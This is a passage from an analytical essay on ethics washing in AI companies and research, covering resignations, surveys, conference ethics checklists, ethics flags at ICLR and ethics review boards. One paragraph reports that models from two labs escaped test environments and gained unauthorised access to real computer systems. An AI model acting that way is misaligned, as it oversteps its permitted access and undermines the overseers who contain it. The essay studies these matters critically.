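Fear was also a theme of the interviews. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left it because he expected he would one day have to blow the whistle on a product, with no protection. Others said the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who often cared most about the work. Many brought up Timnit Gebru.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

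Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. Managers had asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it, and she replied with conditions for staying at the company. Gebru says Google then fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant research. Frimpong calls her departure a dismissal, which takes Gebru's side in the dispute.

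The charge of ethics washing depends more on why the managers wanted the paper withdrawn than on whether she resigned. If they thought it was poor scholarship, they were doing an ordinary part of their job. If they objected because Google was building such models itself, the company welcomed criticism only when it didn't affect its products. To know which reason applied, we would need to know how Google treated equally flawed papers whose conclusions it liked.

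Gebru's team mainly did research, so Google's treatment of it is better evidence of how freely employees could criticise the company than of how well the company reviewed its products. Ethics staff elsewhere who spoke to Ali and colleagues saw the case as a sign of the risks in their field. It could discourage them from speaking up whichever account of Gebru's departure is right.

### Two resignations in 2026

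In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, rather than on the ethics or safety staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon described the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure they are under rather than as fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

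Neither company had responded when Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) was published. The report noted that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon, and quoted a recent Anthropic statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

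Coxon accuses the companies of recklessness, which differs from ethics washing because a company can be open about a danger and still run too great a risk. Hubinger's reply makes it harder to claim that Anthropic is hiding the problem, at least if posts by its senior staff count as part of what it signals. But Anthropic has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading AI companies, so critics can hold it to a demanding standard. Coxon's claims are too general to show whether it meets that standard. An outsider would need to know about particular decisions, such as a launch that went ahead over the objections of safety staff.

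David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, had worked much more directly on the company's public commitments. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current framework for severe risks, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought the problem was the company's culture and did not think another rule would solve it.

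According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when something went wrong. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both statements could be true, since a company can keep improving its safeguards and still release products too quickly for those safeguards to be adequate.

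Some events that summer fit both sides' accounts. The Associated Press reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. Safety concerns can therefore interrupt work at these companies, but the pauses came after the failures, which is the pattern Robinson complained about. He was well placed to know whether safety staff had ever delayed any of his 12 launches, and outsiders would learn more from a record of such delays than from a general verdict on the culture.

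爱范儿 quotes critics who want anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would help readers judge whether the person is sincere. In Spence's terms, a resignation is a costly signal of sincerity if it means giving up a large income, and a weaker one if the person has already made a fortune. Criticism from someone who still owns shares is more credible because they have a financial reason to keep quiet. But a sincere employee can still be wrong about the company, especially about departments where they never worked.

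*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. In October 2026, just before Robinson's essay appeared, the press reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI, which said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until that July, objected that outsiders could not judge this without knowing what kind of information it was. He has a point, because it is normal to dismiss someone for leaking trade secrets, but dismissing someone for revealing a danger to the public would suggest that employees cannot criticise the company freely. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between these departures and Robinson's.

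Because of this secrecy, public complaints may understate the discontent inside a company, but they could also overstate it, since satisfied employees seldom write publicly about their employer. A few resignations can draw attention to a problem, but they can't show what most of the staff think or how often safety staff prevail.

### A survey of people who develop AI

Surveys can reach people who have no grievance. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited two thirds of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through sites like Reddit and LinkedIn. Of the participants with experience developing AI, 68% said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did.

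The answers from about 60 managers were more positive than the interviews. Roughly 60% said their company trained employees in AI ethics, and just as many said it had ethics guidelines. Slightly fewer reported an ethics committee (55%) or regular audits of AI systems for compliance with ethical standards (52%). When asked how effectively their products incorporated ethical principles, 57% answered "moderately" or "extremely", and only 13% called the effort ineffective.

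The managers also said who was responsible for making sure that people followed the principles, and could choose several answers. Only 26 named an ethics committee, although 33 had said their company had one, so at least seven had a committee they did not consider responsible. More managers (64%) named the development team, which may mean that ethics is part of everyday work or that developers are checking their own work.

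Over half of the managers in the survey reported an ethics committee, but only one of the six product managers who answered Ali and colleagues had heard of an ethics team. Company size may explain the difference. Ali and colleagues asked people at very large firms, where an ethics team is easy to overlook, while more than half of the survey's participants worked for organisations with 100 employees or fewer, where a "committee" could be three colleagues who meet occasionally. Interest in AI ethics may also have grown between the two studies, and six people are too few to rule out chance.

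Social desirability bias is another likely reason. Baldwin and colleagues told people beforehand that the survey was about AI practices, without mentioning ethics, so that it would not attract only those who cared about ethics. But the respectable answer is still obvious when a manager is asked whether the company audits its systems. Nobody compared the managers' answers with their companies' records.

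Some of the less flattering answers are easier to believe because the respondents had little to gain by giving them. Only 53% of the analysts who set requirements for AI systems said their company assessed its products for ethical risks, and about 30% thought ethical requirements hindered their projects to some degree.

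## Ethics statements and checklists in AI research papers

Researchers who submit a paper to a leading AI conference often have to describe their own ethical conduct, either in a short statement or on a checklist. Many of these descriptions are published with the paper, so they are a natural place to look for ethics washing by individual researchers. But a statement can be thin or careless for reasons other than insincerity, including what the conference asked for.

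### From NeurIPS 2020 to today's checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring a broader impact statement in every paper. Authors had to discuss positive and negative consequences for society, and the statement did not count towards the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos explain in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) that the organisers gave mixed messages about whether ethical concerns could affect acceptance. They promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned elsewhere that they might reject one on ethical grounds. They also supplied a sentence for authors who saw no consequences: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

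A year later the organisers dropped the separate statement and put a question about negative impacts on a new checklist, alongside others on matters such as reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat the work). According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the organisers said authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Any discussion of impacts now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with more experiments instead. The separate section was still optional in NeurIPS's *2025 FAQ for Authors*, but the checklist is compulsory. Under the conference's *paper information checklist* instructions, organisers reject any paper that omits it, without review.

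Other conferences chose different rules. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, expects authors to discuss risks directly associated with their work, and its *Research Ethics* encourages them to propose ways of reducing those risks where feasible. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), based its Responsible NLP checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS. Since the EMNLP 2025 conference, it has published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, a change announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

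Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the computer security conference USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory for all papers in 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, about one paragraph. The shortest were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

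About 10% of the papers effectively opted out. The share was 25% among theory papers but 2% among applications papers, which suggests that many of these authors were following the instructions. NeurIPS had told them that a statement was unnecessary if their work was very theoretical or had no particular foreseeable application. If laziness were the main reason, we would expect more opt-outs in applied work too. The 10% is probably a slight underestimate, because Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, even if it only explained why the question did not apply.

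The statements tended to emphasize benefits over harms. On average, they contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, and machine-learning researchers also use both words in technical senses, as in "false positive". But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found a similar emphasis. Some authors mentioned no harms. Others added a brief caveat at the end. One team listed the benefits of its method, then noted that armies could use any reinforcement-learning method, including this one.

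Efficiency was the most common impact that Nanayakkara and colleagues counted, appearing in 30% of statements, compared with 24% for bias and 19% for privacy. Authors often presented efficiency as a benefit without saying who would benefit. Some also repeated the organisers' sentence about having no foreseeable consequences without giving a reason. A researcher who copies that sentence may have considered the question carefully and found nothing, or may not have considered it at all.

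In a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. That is very little time for a paper on a new face recognition method, but might be plenty for a proof about how fast an algorithm runs. Some supporters of the requirement said the thinking was the most valuable part. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process had in many ways encouraged minimal effort, since nobody required the statements to meet any standard of quality. They also warned against judging the idea by its first year, when authors had few examples to follow.

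### Optional and required statements in AI music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* by Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) compares two conferences with different rules. In 2024, ISMIR, a conference on analysing and generating music by computer, gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of its 133 papers, 37 (28%) used the page. Six of these only reported that an ethics board had approved the project, and two more reported no ethical issues or just described their data. The other 29 discussed possible harms, most often copyright infringement (13 papers) and the loss of musicians' jobs (8). Only three mentioned the effect on the climate.

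NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues found that 49 of the 50 NIME papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or machine learning included one. Many statements were a single paragraph that closely followed the wording of the conference's template, and few went beyond funding and participant recruitment.

NIME's ethics statements don't establish that compulsory statements are less thoughtful than voluntary ones. The conference's template covers sources of funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, plus any other information that helps to put the research in ethical context. It doesn't mention harm to society, so authors who wrote only about funding and consent had mostly done what the organisers asked. NIME papers also often discuss ethics elsewhere in the text, which a count of ethics statements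 misses.

NeurIPS 2020 is a useful third case because it combined a requirement with a question about society.

| Conference | Rule | What authors had to cover | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NeurIPS 2020** | Required | Positive and negative consequences for society | 90% attempted a statement; benefits got more attention than harms |
| **ISMIR 2024** | Optional | Ethical considerations in general | 28% wrote one; most of these discussed a harm |
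| **NIME 2024–2025** | Required | Funding, conflicts of interest, consent, animal welfare | 98% wrote one; most kept to the listed items |

The wording of the request seems to matter at least as much as whether the statement is compulsory. But this comparison is across different fields and years, and nobody randomly assigned authors to the rules. A better test would be for one conference to give a random half of its authors the NIME template and ask the other half who could be harmed.

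A voluntary ethics statement carries some information that a compulsory one lacks, because the author chose to write it. It is still a weak signal in Spence's sense, because it takes only a paragraph and doesn't count toward the page limit. The absence of a voluntary statement is harder to interpret, since some of the 96 ISMIR papers without one may have raised few ethical issues.

In other cases, authors may stay silent because there is a lot to discuss. Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Twelve had no ethics statement, including one about a model trained on hundreds of thousands of songs copied from the internet. Of the 13 that had one, only two discussed copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem. That is plausible, since a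 company's lawyers would probably not want it to publish an admission that its model might infringe copyright. Requiring a statement would not necessarily help. One paper, about a model trained on about 50,000 songs taken from Spotify, did discuss copyright, but only to argue that what the researchers had done was legal.

The best argument for a requirement is that it reaches people who would not otherwise think about ethics. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, half senior and half junior, for their study of security conferences. USENIX Security adopted its rule partly because the worst problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference, and now uses that experience as a baseline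 for new papers.

However, two junior researchers admitted that they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher feared that strict enforcement would encourage this, much as complicated password rules lead people to reuse weak passwords. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so the positive answers may be too favorable. The two admissions are more believable because they were embarrassing to make, but 20 interviews cannot show how common the practice is.

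### The EMNLP checklists

The published checklists from EMNLP allow a much larger study. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) covers 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main conference and 1,405 in Findings, a companion track for papers with a narrower contribution or less thorough testing. (The paper gives the total as 3,124 in one place. That must be a slip, because 3,214 checklists with 23 questions each make exactly 73,922 answers.)

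The checklist has five main parts, most of which open with a general question followed by more detailed ones. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A". If they answer "yes" to a detailed question, they should point to the relevant section of the paper, and if they answer "no", they should explain why or supply the missing information.

Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 "no" answers from the main conference that needed an explanation. They judged 44.9% of the explanations inadequate because they were empty or no more than about ten words long. Of the 2,074, 213 (about 10%) were empty, and the rest of the 44.9% were short.

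Length is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In an appendix, Jinnath and Zhao offer a model answer to a question about licences: "The artifacts are used with their original license." It is clear and relevant, but its eight words are too few to pass their own test. An author could pass by writing "We carefully considered this important question and concluded that it does not apply to our work", which explains nothing. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word answer can be adequate and suggest that future studies have people read the answers. Yet they recommend that conferences enforce a minimum word count, which would give authors a reason to pad their answers, and a language model can do that in seconds. Their other proposal, that the form reject empty explanations, is better.

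They also looked for logical contradictions. For example, an author might answer "no" when asked whether the project used or created scientific artifacts (such as code, datasets or models), but "yes" when asked whether the paper cites the creators of the artifacts it used. The abstract says 6% of checklists contained a contradiction, but the results give 15.5% for the main conference and 18.1% for Findings, or about one in six overall.

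Jinnath and Zhao attribute these contradictions to carelessness, and they may be right. But most of the contradictions concerned artifacts, and almost every NLP project uses some code or data, so the mistake was probably the "no" to the general question. Authors may have thought "artifacts" meant only things they had made themselves. Jinnath and Zhao point out that the form could prevent all such contradictions by disabling the detailed questions after a "no".

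They claim that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The answer appears to have been "no" for only 223 main-conference papers (12%), so most of the 53% must have chosen "N/A". Neither answer necessarily dismisses the risks. An author who answers "no" admits that the paper doesn't discuss them, and one who answers "N/A" may have considered the risks and found nothing worth reporting, or may have wanted to get past the question quickly. A "no" with the explanation left blank is harder to excuse, but only about 38 main-conference papers (2%) had one.

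Some of the "yes" answers may be inaccurate. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a "Limitations" section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not have time to check systematically whether the cited sections answered the questions, so the number of inaccurate answers is unknown.

Authors answered "yes" far less often to the questions about human participants and annotators than to those about experiments. Jinnath and Zhao see this as evidence that ethics is an afterthought, but projects without participants or annotators have no consent to report, so a fair comparison would include only projects that had them.

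### One question, three interpretations

Authors also disagree about what the answers on the NeurIPS checklist mean. The current form asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) mentions only positive impacts and answers "no". *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also discusses only positive impacts, but it answers "N/A" and explains that its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "yes" because it includes an impact statement, although by its own account that statement reports no societal or ethical concerns, as the work is mostly theoretical.

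A researcher who counted "yes" answers as good practice would rank the third paper above the other two, even though its authors may have discussed impacts the least. All three sets of authors were open about what they had done, so their explanations are more useful than the boxes they ticked. The papers show that honest authors can answer differently in much the same situation, but three papers are too few to show how common this is.

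### Do "yes" answers help a paper get accepted?

If reviewers rewarded "yes" answers, authors would have a reason to exaggerate. The best evidence comes from an earlier NLP checklist that covered reproducibility rather than ethics. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed the checklists of 10,405 accepted and rejected submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. The answers themselves may not have helped, since careful researchers probably do better work and also have more to report.

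The 664 papers with "yes" to every question were an exception, with an acceptance rate between 3 and 10 percentage points below average at each of the four conferences. More than half of all submissions had no new data, so their authors should have marked "N/A" on the item about how new data was collected. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some people ticked "yes" throughout to get past a compulsory form, though they can't tell how many. They infer from the lower acceptance rate that reviewers were judging the papers and not the checklists. If reviewers treat an ethics checklist in the same way, ticking every box would do little to help a paper get accepted.

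Some authors overstate what they have done. Magnusson and colleagues cite a study of NeurIPS 2019 in which 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide their code, but the figure dropped to 27.7% when the study counted only claims confirmed by at least one reviewer. Part of this gap may exist because some reviewers didn't look carefully. But if authors exaggerate about something a reviewer can easily check, they may well exaggerate about things nobody can check, such as how carefully they thought about risks. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers, as EMNLP now does, to make authors more accountable.

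### Naming a danger without reducing it

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce AI systems for breaking into computer networks. The systems choose and carry out attacks largely on their own. Researchers build them to test networks with the owners' permission, but a criminal could use the same software without it. Low risk therefore can't explain thin ethics statements in these papers.

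Possible misuse was mentioned in 57% of the papers, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access to the software or advising defenders on how to stop AI attackers specifically. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had kept the system under control during their own experiments. Half of the papers came with code or attack instructions that anyone could use.

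The gap between 57% and 15% depends partly on how one interprets the many papers that do not mention whether their code is available. Some authors may have withheld their code for safety without saying so. Happe and Cito also tried the most charitable reading, counting every such omission as a precaution and accepting general security advice as a countermeasure. The share of papers with some countermeasure then rose to 70%. They describe a missing measure as a gap in reporting and do not mean it as an accusation.

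Even on the less charitable reading, the gap is not necessarily ethics washing. An author who warns that criminals could misuse a tool has not promised to prevent it. The author may also believe that the code helps defenders more than attackers, but should then say so in the paper. Only 7% of the papers explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead. The charge of ethics washing would be stronger against an author who called a release "responsible" but took no precautions.

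Acknowledging possible misuse seems to be associated with some effort to reduce it. Among papers that acknowledged possible misuse, 52% included at least general advice for defenders, compared with 9% of the others. But general advice, such as hardening a system against attack, is easy to write.

### When thin text is a sign of performance

The mistakes authors make can suggest why their statements are poor. Mistakes by authors who only want to appear ethical should make the work look better, such as claiming to provide code that isn't there, whereas mistakes made in haste can make it look better or worse. The contradictions in the EMNLP checklists fit haste or confusion better than performance, because an author gains nothing by denying the use of any datasets and then describing them.

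If a form is badly designed, many authors are likely to give the same odd answers, and those answers are likely to change when the wording does. Magnusson and colleagues found an example in the reproducibility checklist. Most answers hardly varied between conferences, but the share of "yes" answers to a question about summarising results changed by 27 percentage points when EMNLP reworded it in 2021. Authors had probably not changed their habits that much in a year. Anyone comparing ethics checklists over time should first check whether the questions stayed the same.

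An investigator has to look at the research itself to recognise low risk. "Not applicable" is a reasonable statement for a theorem with no obvious use, but not for a program that identifies people in crowds. The subject area is only a rough guide to risk. In 2020, NeurIPS statements averaged 166 words in papers on computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, and 223 words in papers on language, even without the very long GPT-3 statement.

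Very short statements are also unlikely to be ethics washing. A two-word statement may show that the author didn't care, but it does little to advertise a commitment to ethics. Ethics washing is more likely in long, eloquent statements, especially now that language models can write one for any paper. Investigators should check the specific claims these statements make about conduct, such as "we deleted all names before training".

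Quick feedback could help authors who are merely hurried or confused. In a trial at NeurIPS 2024, a language model commented on authors' checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that 35 survey respondents described specific changes they had made to their papers, although others complained that the model was inaccurate or too strict. The survey does not show whether the changes improved anyone's ethics, and a model that helps authors complete a checklist can also help them make their answers look good. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) applies a harder test by following papers from one submission to the next to see what authors do when a reviewer objects on ethical grounds.

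Conferences can also engage in ethics washing. Requiring ethics statements signals that a field takes its effects on society seriously, but if organisers check only that each paper contains a statement, they have decoupled the requirement from its purpose. Happe and Cito expect the gap they found to persist under the security conferences' 2026 rules because authors can satisfy most of those rules by documenting possible harms without preventing them.

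## What researchers change after an ethics review

A reviewer who objects to the ethics of a project can ask for changes to the project as well as a better ethics statement. The authors might respond by getting consent from the people in their data or keeping a dangerous tool private, or they might only rewrite a paragraph. To find out which they did, someone has to compare the paper before and after the objection.

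### Following flagged papers to their next version

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) makes this comparison for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. ICLR publishes all submissions and their reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, for example over concerns about privacy or discrimination.

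The research team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found flags on 2,498. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team then searched a database of academic papers for later versions of these. Authors often change a paper's title, coauthors or scope, so a program ranked the possible matches and the team read the top 601. They confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project.

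For each of these, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
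| Mainly methods, such as the data or the evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Only 76 papers (17%) showed a change to the research itself. In some cases the researchers had removed information that identified people, and in others they had added safety evaluations or gone to an ethics board.

### Why concessions disappear

Authors who submit to ICLR can reply to their reviewers before the decision, and the reviewers can then raise their scores. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often conceded part of an ethical objection in these replies, then left the concession out of the next version of the paper. They don't say how many authors did this.

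Authors' incentives make it unsurprising when promised changes are not made. Conceding an ethical objection can raise a paper's score immediately, before any of the promised work is done. Once ICLR has rejected the paper, its reviewers have no further say, and the next conference's reviewers may never hear of the objection. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the objection. In one case that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others, who had flagged no ethical problem, gave it a 4 or a 5. An author who wants the paper accepted next time would do better to work on the technical complaints.

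Authors can behave like this without being cynical. Some may intend to add an evaluation but run out of time before the next deadline. Others never accepted the objection, and argued in their replies that it was a dispute about the conventions of their field. Nishi and colleagues also interviewed three authors. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods largely unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip. Another thought several of the concerns were fair and recruited 5,000 people to annotate data again, but still described the main criticism as one about presentation. Even a large change to a project may therefore have little to do with the ethics flag.

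Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the disclosure without telling the paper's other reviewers about the earlier verdict. This would keep pressure on authors after a rejection, but it would be hard to enforce for papers previously submitted to conferences with private reviews, since authors could leave out the flag.

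### What the 17% figure can support

The study leaves out anyone who dropped a project because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. They found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Most of their authors may have given up for other reasons, or published versions that the search missed. But if even 100 had dropped their projects because of the ethical concern, the share who changed course would rise from 17% to 32%. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors could have made changes while the reviewers still had leverage.

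The effect of the flags could also be smaller than 17%, because some authors would have made the same changes without a flag.

A more serious problem is that the study doesn't compare ethical criticism with other kinds. Authors may also ignore most requests for an extra experiment, which would make this a weakness of peer review in general. To show that authors take ethical criticism less seriously than technical criticism, Nishi and colleagues would need to count how many technical objections to the same 446 papers led to changes.

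Some of the flags may also have been mistaken. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the authors had already been following the relevant practice before the reviewer raised it. The 25 were chosen to cover different situations, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of all flags are wrong. An author who had consent but forgot to mention it only needs to add a sentence. If a reviewer objects only that a paper doesn't discuss misuse, adding the discussion does what the reviewer asked. Both additions would presumably count as changes of wording. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

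The study is good evidence that an ethics flag on a rejected paper seldom leads to a visible change in the research. It is much weaker evidence of ethics washing, since an author who openly disputes a flag and changes nothing has not signalled a commitment. A better test would use ICLR's public records to count how many authors who promised a specific change in their replies went on to make it.

### Reviews that come too late

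By the time a conference sees a paper, the authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments. This is also true in computer security, where three of the four leading conferences have set up research ethics committees since 2022, partly because of a controversy over University of Minnesota researchers who had submitted deliberately vulnerable code to the Linux project without its consent. As Hantke and colleagues describe the process, reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members question the authors, and the committee makes a recommendation to the conference chairs. Authors can still fix some problems at this stage, for instance by warning a company about a flaw in its software, but they can't undo the mistreatment of research participants.

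One interviewee had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The 20 interviewees liked the idea of a single committee for all four, rating it 4.0 out of 5 on average, but many doubted it was practical. The existing committees see only the papers that reviewers flag, so one interviewee suggested checking a random sample of the rest.

These conferences may still influence research in ways that a study of resubmissions would miss. A senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that some questionable studies that were possible 15 years ago could not happen today. If so, ethics review may work mainly by deterring researchers from starting such projects. But this is one person's impression, and greater awareness of ethics could have had the same effect without committees.

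Three junior researchers wanted to be able to consult a committee before starting a project. Two senior interviewees said such a service had existed but closed, partly because few people used it. Voluntary advice is also likely to miss authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work.

### When funding depends on the review

Stanford University made early review a condition of funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran. Researchers who apply for funding from a large AI institute at Stanford must write at least a page on the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. University ethics boards generally don't consider such risks, because American rules require them to protect the people taking part in a study and to disregard the long-range effects of applying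 its results.

The institute first decides which proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each one, and the review panel can ask the applicants to respond to its concerns. The institute releases no money until the review is complete, but it still makes the final decision. In the early rounds, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking for specific design decisions that would reduce the risk.

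The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and testing them with diverse groups of students.

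Another team wanted to use sensors to detect stress at work. An oppressive employer could use such a system to monitor staff. The team at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After a discussion, the panel accepted a commitment to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. That commitment might influence other researchers, but under Nishi and colleagues' scheme it would probably count as a change of wording.

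In a survey of the small projects' lead researchers, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. Of the 16 people interviewed, only four could name something they had changed. Two of these described significant changes, including one whose team was rethinking its project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun. One thought the panel's advice could have made a difference, but had already collected the data.

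This evidence relies heavily on self-reports, which social desirability bias can distort. Twelve of the 35 projects did not answer the survey. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. There is somewhat firmer evidence in the documents, which show that panel members raised an ethical issue the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 small proposals. We don't know how many applicants used this new information. The organisers planned to look at the projects again in their annual grant reports, when they could check whether, for example, the AI tutors really did assume a teacher in the room.

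In the survey, 73% of respondents also thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. That could be because the review improved the projects, or because, like the unread economic forecasts in Meyer and Rowan's account, it gave researchers something to point to if anyone complained.

The Stanford scheme had been running for five years when Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on that experience in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, and Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for selecting projects. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme also reviewed ethics before funding. Applicants filled in a checklist about their own project, and independent experts then screened many of the proposals in line for a grant, according to *Ethics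 issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

### One approval number, 248 studies

Researchers can cite a committee's approval in their papers long after the review. Readers usually see one sentence about the approval and perhaps a reference number, and have to trust that the committee approved the study as the paper describes it.

In *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023) noticed the same ethics approval numbers recurring in papers from the IHU Méditerranée Infection, a medical research institute in Marseille known for promoting hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. They searched Google Scholar for one of the numbers, 09-022, and found it in 248 studies. These involved stool, urine and vaginal samples, both adults and children, and countries including France, Senegal and Saudi Arabia. In total, they identified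 456 studies with possible ethical or legal problems.

A repeated approval number is only grounds for suspicion, because one approved project can legitimately produce several papers. Settling the matter requires reading the approval, but in 2023 the team could obtain only an outline of the main one. They wrote to 85 journals, and 19 had replied by the time the team published.

Frank, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance*, got much further. Partly by using France's procedure for public access to administrative documents, they obtained 23 of the 68 approvals cited in the papers that concerned them. Those 23 documents covered, or were supposed to cover, 374 papers. At least 304 of the papers (81%) described work that did not match the approval they cited. (Another passage puts the number at 283, or 76%.)

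Approval 09-022 allowed researchers to grow bacteria from stool samples that their laboratory already had. By 2026, 258 papers had cited it, but only 15 seemed potentially compatible with it. Another approval, for a trial of insecticide-treated underwear against body lice in homeless shelters, also appeared in 18 unrelated studies, including one on screening for tuberculosis.

Even a matching approval might have been weak evidence of a proper review. The institute's own committee had issued many of the approvals, and government inspectors found that its six members were either close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. The committee's form did not set out the study's protocol, so members could hardly judge how researchers would treat the participants.

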